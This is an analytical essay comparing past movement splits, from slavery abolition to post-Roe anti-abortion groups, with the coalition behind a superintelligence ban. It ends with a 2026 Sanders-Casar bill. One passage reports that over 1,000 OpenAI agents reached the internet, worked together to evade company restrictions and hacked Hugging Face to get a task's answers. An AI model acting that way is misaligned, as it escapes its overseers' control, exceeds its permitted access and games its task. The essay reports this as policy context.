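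Her evidence came from Clarkson, who had looked at more than 500,000 freed people, including those of St Domingo (now Haiti), and reported no case of bad behaviour. His report was too favourable, because Haiti's new rulers had ordered the killing of most of the remaining French residents in 1804. Heyrick's own remedy was a boycott, and she claimed that slavery would collapse if a tenth of the British population gave up West Indian sugar. Almost a quarter of Leicester, her home town, had done so by June 1825, but the boycott never spread widely enough to test her claim.

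The preface to an 1837 American edition of Heyrick's pamphlet credits it with changing the leaders' minds. If it did, the change took six years, and financial pressure also contributed. In April 1830, the women's anti-slavery society in Birmingham voted to withhold its usual £50 donation until the national society gave up the word "gradual", which it did the following month.

The planters had discredited gradualism too. King's College London's *The abolitionists* describes how assemblies in the older colonies delayed laws to improve the treatment of slaves and made little effort to enforce the ones they passed. Public interest in abolition grew in those years, and by 1830 campaigners had concluded that only Parliament could end slavery. Heyrick was right that gradualism would fail, but it failed mainly because the planters resisted it.

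In 1831, younger and more radical campaigners began running the Agency Committee, which sent paid lecturers around the country. King's College London presents it as the society's own creation, while other historians describe it as a revolt against a cautious leadership. The committee became a separate body in 1832. Opponents claimed that its demand for "immediate" abolition meant declaring every slave free overnight. George Thompson, one of the lecturers, replied that nobody in the society had ever imagined this and that "immediate" only marked a contrast with "gradual". He said he could use similar quibbling to show that "gradual" meant never.

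Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the cause in Parliament, also came to think that small differences in wording mattered. When he proposed a motion on ending slavery in the early 1830s, the minister Lord Althorp offered to accept it with a few added words referring to the resolutions of 1823. Buxton's friends in the House begged him to agree, calling the difference nominal. He forced a vote and lost, but he kept the 1823 conditions out of his own demand. Nate Soares made the opposite choice when he supported the superintelligence statement despite his objections to its conditions.

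The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 gave neither gradualists nor immediatists quite what they had asked for. When it took effect in August 1834, it freed only children under six. Other enslaved people became "apprentices", who had to keep working for a former owner for four to six more years. Owners received £20 million in compensation, while the people they had enslaved received nothing. Gradualists could regard apprenticeship as preparation for freedom, but many immediatists considered it slavery under another name. They campaigned against it, and under public pressure the colonial assemblies ended it in 1838.

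According to the Voluntary Action History Society's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013), differences among the campaigners became more obvious after emancipation, when they no longer had a clear agenda to unite them. Some turned to slavery in other countries but disagreed about how Britain should oppose it.

### The American split of 1840

Horace Seldon, who studied the American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, thinks Heyrick's pamphlet probably influenced him. Garrison founded his newspaper, *The Liberator*, in 1831 and helped found the American Anti-Slavery Society two years later. The society's official aim was immediate abolition, and by 1840 it claimed about 200,000 members.

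In May 1840, the society's annual meeting voted by 557 to 451 to put a woman, Abby Kelley, on its business committee. Lewis Tappan, a wealthy merchant who had helped to finance the society, walked out with his supporters and set up a rival organisation. The two sides had also been arguing about politics and religion. Garrison condemned the churches, and he rejected political parties because he thought the Constitution protected slavery. Other abolitionists had just founded the Liberty Party and nominated a candidate for president.

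Both sides still wanted slavery to end immediately. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Abolitionist Movement* attributes the split to strategy and tactics, which is mostly right. But Garrison also saw women's equality as an end in itself, while Tappan saw it as one of several radical causes that Garrison was imposing on an anti-slavery society. They disagreed about what else opponents of slavery had to accept. The signatories of the superintelligence statement are at greater risk of such a split than the abolitionists were, because people like Steve Bannon and Susan Rice agree on so little besides the statement.

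### Opposing the spread of slavery

The American campaign to keep slavery out of the western territories left open what should happen to slavery where it already existed, much as the nuclear freeze did for existing weapons. Abolitionists could join because they expected slavery to die out if it couldn't expand. People who were content to leave it in the South could also join, including some who cared little about the enslaved. David Wilmot, the congressman who proposed in 1846 to bar slavery from any land taken from Mexico, said he wanted to preserve that land for free white labour.

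The narrower demand attracted far more voters:

| Party and election | Position on slavery | Share of the presidential vote |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty Party, 1844 | Abolitionist | About 2% |
| Free Soil Party, 1848 | No extension | About 10% |
| Republican Party, 1856 | No extension | About 33% |
| Republican Party, 1860 | No extension | Just under 40% |

Wording explains only part of the growth, because other things had changed by 1860, including the collapse of the Whig Party and violence between settlers in Kansas. Most Liberty Party members joined the Free Soilers in 1848, while a minority held out for a fully abolitionist party.

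The Republicans' disagreements over slavery's future became clear after they won the presidency. As southern states seceded in early 1861, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently protected slavery in the states that had it. Republicans divided over the proposal, and Abraham Lincoln said he had no objection to it. Too few states ratified it before the Civil War made it moot, and by 1865 the same party had pushed through an amendment abolishing slavery throughout the country, except as a punishment for crime. Leaving slavery's ultimate fate open had helped the party build a winning coalition, but its members' disagreement over that fate was settled only through war.

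### Farm animals

Heyrick favoured reform in the treatment of animals. In 1823 she criticised a new law against cruelty to cattle as inadequate and called for inspection, education and better legislation. Animal advocates still argue over whether such laws help to end the use of animals or to prolong it.

Gary Francione, an American law professor, argued for abolishing animal use in his 1996 book *Rain Without Thunder*. He wrote that as long as animals are legally property, welfare laws will protect them only as far as it suits their owners. In his view, a rule that gives hens slightly larger cages changes nothing fundamental and reassures customers that they can buy eggs with a clear conscience. He was especially critical of campaigners who pursued welfare reforms as a means to abolition. He accepted some partial steps, but he wanted outright bans on particular uses of animals, along with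 efforts to persuade people to become vegan.

Reformers reply that billions of animals will live and die on farms before any society is ready for abolition, and that better laws reduce their suffering. Reforms may also make animal products more expensive and get people used to the idea that animals have interests. The political theorist Robert Garner, who debated Francione in a joint book, defended regulation as worthwhile in itself and politically achievable.

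The evidence doesn't settle who is right. After California required more space for laying hens in 2015, the economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated that egg prices there were about 22% higher over roughly the first 21 months, though the effect had shrunk to about 9% by the end. Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk found that American news coverage of animal welfare slightly reduced demand for pork and poultry. Both results are mild evidence against Francione's fear that customers will become complacent. But two centuries of welfare laws have not brought abolition close, and the number of farmed animals has risen greatly, mainly because there are more people and they can afford more meat. Nobody can observe what would have happened without those laws.

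### Abortion opponents after 2022

American opponents of abortion could postpone their main disagreement for almost 50 years. In 1973, the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in Roe v. Wade, which prevented states from banning it outright. The large anti-abortion organisations therefore pursued laws that made abortion harder to obtain, and how the law should treat a woman who had an illegal abortion was largely a theoretical question.

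The split became a practical matter in May 2022, when a leaked draft showed that the US Supreme Court was about to overturn Roe v. Wade. Louisiana legislators advanced a bill that would have classified abortion as homicide and allowed prosecutors to charge the woman. On 12 May, the day the Louisiana House was due to vote, more than 70 anti-abortion organisations published a letter to state lawmakers. The organisations wrote that any measure to criminalise or punish women "is not pro-life" (Catholic News Agency, 2022). The signatories included the US Conference of Catholic Bishops and National Right to Life (CNN, 2022).

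States Newsroom's *Louisiana Right to Life opposes bill that would classify abortion as homicide* shows that the state's leading anti-abortion group had already come out against the bill. The House voted 65 to 26 to remove the criminal penalties, according to KFF Health News, and the sponsor withdrew the bill. This was six weeks before the court overturned Roe, so the expectation of victory was enough to make the disagreement public.

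The activists who wanted such bills call themselves abolitionists. They argue that if a fetus is a person, consistency requires applying the law against homicide to everyone who kills one. Bradley Pierce, who heads the Foundation to Abolish Abortion, told The 19th (2025) that the major organisations prefer a policy granting women "legal immunity to commit prenatal homicide". From the opposite side, Soohoo (2026) argues in *True Abolition* that all criminal abortion laws assume that protecting life requires the state to control pregnant people, and that these bills are the most extreme product of that assumption.

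The mainstream groups answer partly on principle. National Right to Life News (2022) quotes the organisation's president, Carol Tobias, describing the woman as a second victim of the abortion. Christopher Dodson (2025) spoke against a similar bill for North Dakota's Catholic dioceses. He told legislators that the woman's act was terribly wrong but that compassion should guide their response.

They also have a tactical answer. Kristan Hawkins, the president of Students for Life of America, predicts that the first prosecution would turn the public against the whole movement, with headlines saying it wants to jail and execute women (States Newsroom, *Unpopular abortion-homicide bills won’t fade, concerning reproductive rights advocates*, 2026). Opinion research from before the 2024 election, in the same article, supports her caution. Between 57% and 70% of Republicans in six swing states did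 not want abortion to be a crime before a fetus could survive outside the womb.

Even so, Hawkins does not describe the dispute as one about ends. In *When "Abolition" Becomes the Enemy of Saving Lives*, she happily adopts the phrase an abolitionist uses for his own group, "incrementalists toward abolition". But the two sides are still hostile to each other. Texas Alliance for Life (2026) accuses abolitionists of testifying against every key Texas bill, including the state's near-total ban, and so siding with Planned Parenthood, the country's largest provider of abortions. *How Pro-Life Republican Leaders Are Delaying the End of Abortion* (2026), an abolitionist article in The Western Journal, criticizes a South Carolina committee for advancing a bill to regulate abortion while leaving an abolition bill pending.

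Abolitionists have gained supporters, but few of their bills have come to a vote. The Foundation to Abolish Abortion counted 16 bills in 14 states in 2025, backed by 122 Republican lawmakers (The Daily Wire, 2025). Only one reached a floor vote. By early June 2026, the Guttmacher Institute (2026), which supports abortion rights, had counted 14 bills in eight states that would explicitly criminalise the pregnant person. Human Life Review, an anti-abortion journal, reports that calls to prosecute women are spreading beyond people who call themselves abolitionists.

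### Whether an extreme wing helps the moderates

Hawkins fears what sociologists call a negative radical flank effect. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Herbert Haines uses the term for the ways a movement's radicals help or harm the reputation and effectiveness of its moderates. He tested the idea on the American civil rights movement, first in a 1984 article and later in his book *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*.

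Haines tracked the income that seven organisations received from outside sources such as foundations, churches, companies and the government. The organisations ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical. The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total grew sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, outside income generally fell for SNCC and for the Congress of Racial Equality, the next most radical group. Haines concluded that the rise of radical groups had led white donors to support the moderates rather than turn against the movement.

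The data are weak, however. Morgan's *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990) points out that 46% of the income figures were estimates or missing. Haines also credited the Black Panthers and Black Muslims with making moderates more acceptable, but did not analyse those two groups' income. Donors may also have had other reasons to give. The Rockefeller Archive Center notes that the Ford Foundation's largest civil rights grants in the late 1960s went to the Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, but a cautious foundation might have chosen established groups even if no radicals had existed.

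*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, people read about an animal rights group and rated it. The researchers separately varied the group's agenda (improving factory farms or ending all human consumption of animals) and its tactics (peaceful marches or actions such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks in blood). Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

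| Change in the first group | Average support for that group | Average support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| From moderate to radical tactics | Fell from 3.94 to 2.99 | Rose from 5.01 to 5.25 |
| From moderate to radical agenda | Fell from 4.46 to 2.53 | No significant change |

The second study repeated the design with climate groups. As in the first study, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group, this time from 69.31 to 73.15, and a radical agenda made no significant difference. In both studies, the gain was only about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers varied. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, so people identified with it more. But in the first study, the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained.

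Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours this result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Other studies found broadly similar results. In a survey of 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in 2022, greater awareness of the protesters was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two experiments. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in a British campaign over university catering, but in an American anti-fracking campaign it only reduced support for the radicals.

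An extreme wing can also damage the whole cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business summarises six earlier experiments, by a team that included Willer and Feinberg, in which extreme protests made people identify less with movements such as animal rights. These findings are compatible if the effect depends on whether the public can tell a movement's groups apart. When people can, moderates look reasonable by comparison, especially if they openly disown the radicals, as the anti-abortion groups did in their 2022 letter. If opponents convince people that the groups are the same, the moderates are likely to share the blame.

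That is a problem for a petition, because all its signatories appear on the same list. Sriram Krishnan could call the superintelligence statement a "Stop AI" letter without distinguishing between the people who signed it. If the experimental results apply here, campaigners who seek a permanent ban by lawful means would mainly lose support for themselves. They would do little to make a conditional ban look moderate, because a radical agenda alone had no such effect in the experiments.

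### What set off the splits

Few of these quarrels began over goals. Heyrick and the gradualists both wanted to end slavery, as did Garrison and Tappan, and most abortion opponents on either side of the Louisiana bill wanted abortion to be illegal. The animal movement comes closest to a dispute over goals, because some reformers would accept humane farming, but Francione aimed much of his criticism at people who shared his goal.

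| Trigger | Example | Why it divided people |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The 1833 Act; the end of Roe | It removed the shared opponent or obstacle and forced a choice of what to do next |
| A concrete bill | Louisiana's homicide bill | Each group had to support or oppose an exact text |
| Money | The Birmingham women's £50 | Donors could make a difference in wording costly to ignore |
| Tactics and other causes | Abby Kelley's appointment; the dispute over political parties | Agreement on one issue did not extend to how to campaign or what else to believe |

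A bill is the hardest of these to avoid, as the nuclear freeze campaign found when its slogan reached Congress. Within weeks, Louisiana's bill publicly divided people who had marched together for decades. A split doesn't always defeat the cause. British campaigners won the 1833 Act soon after they quarreled over immediate abolition. The superintelligence coalition could face the same pressure to split as soon as a legislator proposes either a ban with a definite end or a permanent one.

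## How the coalition responded to a permanent ban proposed in Congress

In September 2026, eleven months after the statement, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a federal law that would ban superintelligence permanently. The statement's signatories, who had backed a ban with two conditions for lifting it, now had to consider a ban with no such conditions. Six months earlier, many of them had endorsed a second shared text that reworded both conditions.

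### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, on subjects from chatbots for children to the criminal liability of executives. According to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, members of the coalition wrote it at several in-person workshops and finalised it after a ratification meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January. The institute announced the declaration on 4 March.

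One principle, headed "No Superintelligence Race", would prohibit the development of superintelligence "until" scientists broadly agree that it "can be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The 2025 statement has "not lifted before" instead of "until", and "will be done" instead of "can be done". The principle's wording is more favourable to the "not yet" camp, because the ban would end without anyone having to lift it once the conditions were met, and scientists would have to agree only that superintelligence can be built safely, not that the companies building it will do so.

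Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) had to agree only "with the spirit" of its principles, not with every word. They included Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Johnnie Moore also endorsed it, although he had called it immoral to create superintelligent machines. The organisations included a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The declaration's website also lists ControlAI, PauseAI and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaign on the dangers of advanced AI.

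Another principle in the declaration could also appeal to people who never want superintelligence. It bans the design of AI systems that can replicate themselves, "autonomously self-improve" or resist being shut down, and it includes no condition for lifting the ban. Many researchers expect superintelligence to come from AI that improves itself. If they are right, then even after scientists and the public had approved superintelligence, this principle would still ban the most likely way of building it.

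Unlike the 2025 statement, the declaration also opposes AI monopolies and calls for companies to share the economic gains broadly. The ban on superintelligence does not depend on these separate principles, so governments could meet both conditions for lifting it while the gains still went to a few companies.

### How Sanders moved from a conditional moratorium to a permanent ban

Three weeks after the declaration appeared, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill's findings quote the 2025 statement, including the words "not lifted before", and name Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio among the statement's supporters. The bill lists them among experts and executives who have called for "regulation and reasonable pauses". Sanders therefore used the statement to support a temporary measure.

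His data-centre moratorium was conditional too. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, shared the economic gains with workers and protected the places where the centres stood. One of those laws also had to contain a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Write *L* for "the moratorium ends", *C* for "Congress has passed the required laws" and *T* for "one of them expressly ends the moratorium". The rule is then

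*L* ↔ (*C* and *T*).

Because of *T*, the moratorium could not lapse without a decision, even though the bill uses the word "until". This protects opponents of data centres in the same way that "not lifted before" protects opponents of superintelligence. The bill also lists the laws that supporters of data centres would need and identifies the body that could pass them, which the statement does not do for its "not yet" signatories.

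Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, proposing to "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" other advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sanders cited a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and worked together to evade the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. According to Axios, the agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a task they had been set.

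Incidents like this are a strong reason to stop now but a weaker one to stop permanently, since engineers might learn to prevent them. Most of the sponsors' arguments also support a temporary ban better than a permanent one. Casar wanted to ban AI systems "too powerful to control". Sanders, in a post on X, defined superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". A superintelligence that people could reliably control would not fit that definition. He also said that people in America and throughout the world "must determine that future", which sounds much like the statement's second condition.

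Sanders presented the bill as a way to make AI companies keep their promises. But Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised only to pause or stop if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards. Those promises support the bill's temporary pause better than its permanent ban.

### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September, the Future of Life Institute brought Sanders and Bannon together at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Curi reported that Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and blamed both parties for doing too little. Bannon, speaking after him, also attacked the technology industry's power and said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

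Sanders and Bannon differed most over China. Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to deny China American chips and technology first, then regulate AI at home. A government could combine parts of the two plans, for instance by using access to chips as leverage in the negotiations. But it could not pause American development immediately, as Sanders proposed, if it waited to regulate AI at home until it had cut off China, as Bannon wanted.

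Sanders told the audience that he would introduce his bill for a permanent ban the following week. Six months earlier, the institute had published a declaration that set conditions for lifting a ban. Giving Sanders a platform does not necessarily mean that the institute had changed its position, since Bannon spoke from the same stage and the institute did not adopt his policy on China.

### What the bill would prohibit

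Sanders and Casar unveiled the full bill on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that it bans both building and deploying superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

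The sponsors had used a broader definition three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the planned law, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. On the day they announced the plan, OpenAI released a commercial model called Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it might be artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. If he was right, a law using that definition would have made Astra illegal on the day of its release.

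| Text | How well the AI must perform | On how many tasks | Other ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 statement | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all | None |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | As well as humans, or better | A broad range | Easy to modify to that level; able to disempower humanity |
| Bill as Stan reported it, 23 September | Better than humans | Most | Able to destroy or disempower humanity |

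Even the narrower version covers much more than the Future of Life Institute's definition in the statement, which describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans". A system that beats the average adult at 70 out of 100 kinds of mental work, but beats the best specialist at only ten, would fall far short of that definition. Under the bill, it would be a superintelligence if "human cognitive performance" means the average adult's, but not if it means the best specialist's.

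Dean Ball had predicted this problem in his debate with Max Tegmark. The bill's breadth also means that a permanent ban would prohibit more. Daniel Kokotajlo hopes to spend years with AI about as good as the best human experts before anyone builds superintelligence, and this bill might ban such AI permanently. Even Moore could object, because he wants companies to develop powerful AI tools quickly, and the bill might outlaw a tool that beat most people at most tasks.

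The part of the definition about disempowering humanity covers any system able to do so, even one that never would. A superintelligence proven safe could still overthrow a government if somebody removed its safeguards, so the ban would still apply after engineers had solved the control problem that Sanders and Casar give as their reason for it.

Sanders and Casar list no condition for lifting the ban in their summary, and Stan mentions none in reporting on the bill's text. Congress could still repeal the ban, and a government could loosen it without repealing it. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and that department would have to judge whether a powerful new model beat people at "most" tasks. The two camps would then argue about whether a given system was a superintelligence, rather than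 whether the conditions for lifting a conditional ban had been met.

For other advanced AI, the bill would immediately pause work on systems whose training took 10²⁵ or more calculations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the model that the 2023 pause letter used as its limit, at about twice that number. The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

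This condition is much easier to meet than the statement's two, because it requires a working regulator but not scientific consensus or evidence of public support. On the other hand, a president who disliked the department could hardly leave it unstaffed, because that would prolong the pause. Supporters of AI would have a reason to help set up the regulator, which is unusual for an industry facing new rules.

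Accounts of the bill differ on how it would treat a third group of systems. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar highlighted a ban on AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. The sponsors' announcement listed systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those the law would ban, but in their summary the agency would supervise the removal of that ability. A company whose chatbot sometimes deceives its users might have to destroy the model if the law bans such systems, but would have to repair it if the law only requires removing the ability.

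People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution.

### Who supported the bill

Some of the first supporters worked at the companies that the bill would restrict. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, includes a statement by Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who made clear that he was not speaking for his employer. He said that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe and that a ban "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future".

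Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Neither man said superintelligence would be wrong in itself. Scholz's reason for a ban might no longer apply if companies changed course, and Cerón Uribe's would weaken if the odds of a good outcome improved.

They supported a permanent ban for reasons that are at least compatible with wanting a conditional one. In 2025, people such as Tsvi had done the opposite, signing a statement that set conditions for lifting the ban even though they wanted a more lasting one. Someone who wants a conditional ban can justify backing a permanent one on the grounds that a later Congress can repeal it. That justification is weaker if they expect Congress to be slow, since a repeal would need majorities in both houses and either the president's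 signature or enough votes to override a veto.

ControlAI came close to supporting the bill. On the day the bill was unveiled, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act now instead of "waiting for another warning shot". Both camps want an immediate prohibition, so the appeal does not show whether he thinks it should be permanent. He had earlier co-written a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, which suggests that a long but temporary ban would satisfy him.

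### Who held back

Within the coalition, Brendan Steinhauser rejected the permanent ban most clearly. He runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right".

Steinhauser did not say what he would change. He may have objected to the ban being permanent, since a conditional ban is more measured, but he could equally have meant the prison sentences, the broad definition or the immediate pause. In an opinion piece three weeks earlier, he had called for Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement on AI. That suggests he thought an international deal was more urgent than a law binding only American companies.

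News reports of the announcement and the unveiling mention no position on the bill from Bannon, Beck, Bengio, Russell, PauseAI or the Future of Life Institute. This is not evidence that they oppose the bill, because each could find something in it to support.

| Signatory or group | Fits their stated views | Conflicts with their stated views, or may do |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon | Government approval before release; export controls | A treaty with China; a domestic pause before China is cut off |
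| Glenn Beck | Permanent prohibition, which he has proposed for AI personhood | A large new federal department, which conservatives tend to oppose |
| Yoshua Bengio | International agreements; independent scientific advice | A ban that would still apply to a design he had proved safe |
| Stuart Russell | Licensing of the most advanced AI | A ban that no safety case could end |
| PauseAI | An immediate pause | A ban with no end, since it campaigns for a pause until people can build such AI safely |
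| Future of Life Institute | A prohibition on superintelligence now | No lifting conditions, although both of its shared texts have them |

The temporary pause could be as inconvenient for Bengio as the permanent ban. Training his safer design would take enough computing power to exceed the bill's threshold, so he would have to wait for the department's rules before starting. He could then build it only up to the point where it counted as a superintelligence.

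### Whether permanence was the obstacle

None of the objections in these reports is explicitly about permanence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that AI already in use has the traits the sponsors want to ban, by their own account. The sponsors' description of OpenAI's agents evading restrictions partly supports this objection. Adding conditions for lifting the ban would not answer it, because it concerns the bill's definition.

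Casar said other critics, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Trump rejected the whole approach. The day before the unveiling, he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he had repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Someone who sees superintelligence as a prize would also oppose a conditional ban.

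The sponsors' politics may also have discouraged conservatives. Sanders is an independent who has twice run for the Democratic presidential nomination, and Casar, a Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. In June, Sanders had also proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. A Republican signatory might hesitate to endorse his bill whatever its terms for lifting the ban. Republican voters seem less reluctant. A majority of them supported the proposal in the Data for Progress poll, though it did not separate the ban from the pause.

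The bill is therefore a poor test of how the coalition would respond to a permanent ban, because it did more than remove the 2025 statement's conditions for lifting the ban. It also broadened the definition, paused work on other advanced AI, created a department and added prison penalties. A better test would offer signatories two versions of the same bill, one with the statement's conditions and one without. If Steinhauser backed only the version with conditions, that would show he had objected to the ban's permanence.

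Signatories also had little need to choose. The Fortune report described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, so anyone who disliked part of it could stay silent without affecting the outcome. The American anti-abortion groups faced more pressure in 2022, when they published their letter on the day Louisiana's House was due to vote. A scheduled vote on a superintelligence ban might similarly expose disagreements that the September announcement did not.

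### Rival bills and the state of the proposal

Several other federal proposals would let companies deploy advanced AI if they met certain requirements. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced one of them, S. 2938, before the 2025 statement appeared. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill forbids anyone to deploy an advanced AI system "unless that person is in compliance" with a federal evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Congress Docket lists the bill's threshold as more than 10²⁶ calculations, at least ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. A company could meet Hawley's condition through its own conduct, without any wider agreement among scientists.

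A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is closer to the statement's safety condition. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the terms it defines include "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and independent organisations to verify what developers do. To define an acceptable level, legislators would at least have to confront the question on which Russell, Bengio and Kokotajlo differ.

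The day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that the bill would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Companies could ignore the guidelines, so the bill contains no ban and needs no condition for lifting one.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would have to happen first |
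|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Superintelligence | Nothing would end the ban except repeal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Work on other advanced AI | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
| Data-centre moratorium | Building and upgrading AI data centres | New laws, one of which expressly ends the moratorium |
| Hawley's S. 2938 | Deployment of advanced AI | Compliance with a federal evaluation programme |
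| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nothing | No condition, because the guidelines are voluntary |

Public consent has almost disappeared from these proposals. Only Sanders's data-centre bill comes close, by requiring laws that let affected communities approve or reject a data centre. As in the debate over genome editing, lawmakers and experts have found it easier to write safety rules than to specify how the public would give or refuse consent.

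The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had no bill number when Roll Call reported on its unveiling, and neither house of Congress had passed it by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce theirs. They could narrow the definition or add conditions for lifting the ban, and the signatories would have another chance to say which version they support.
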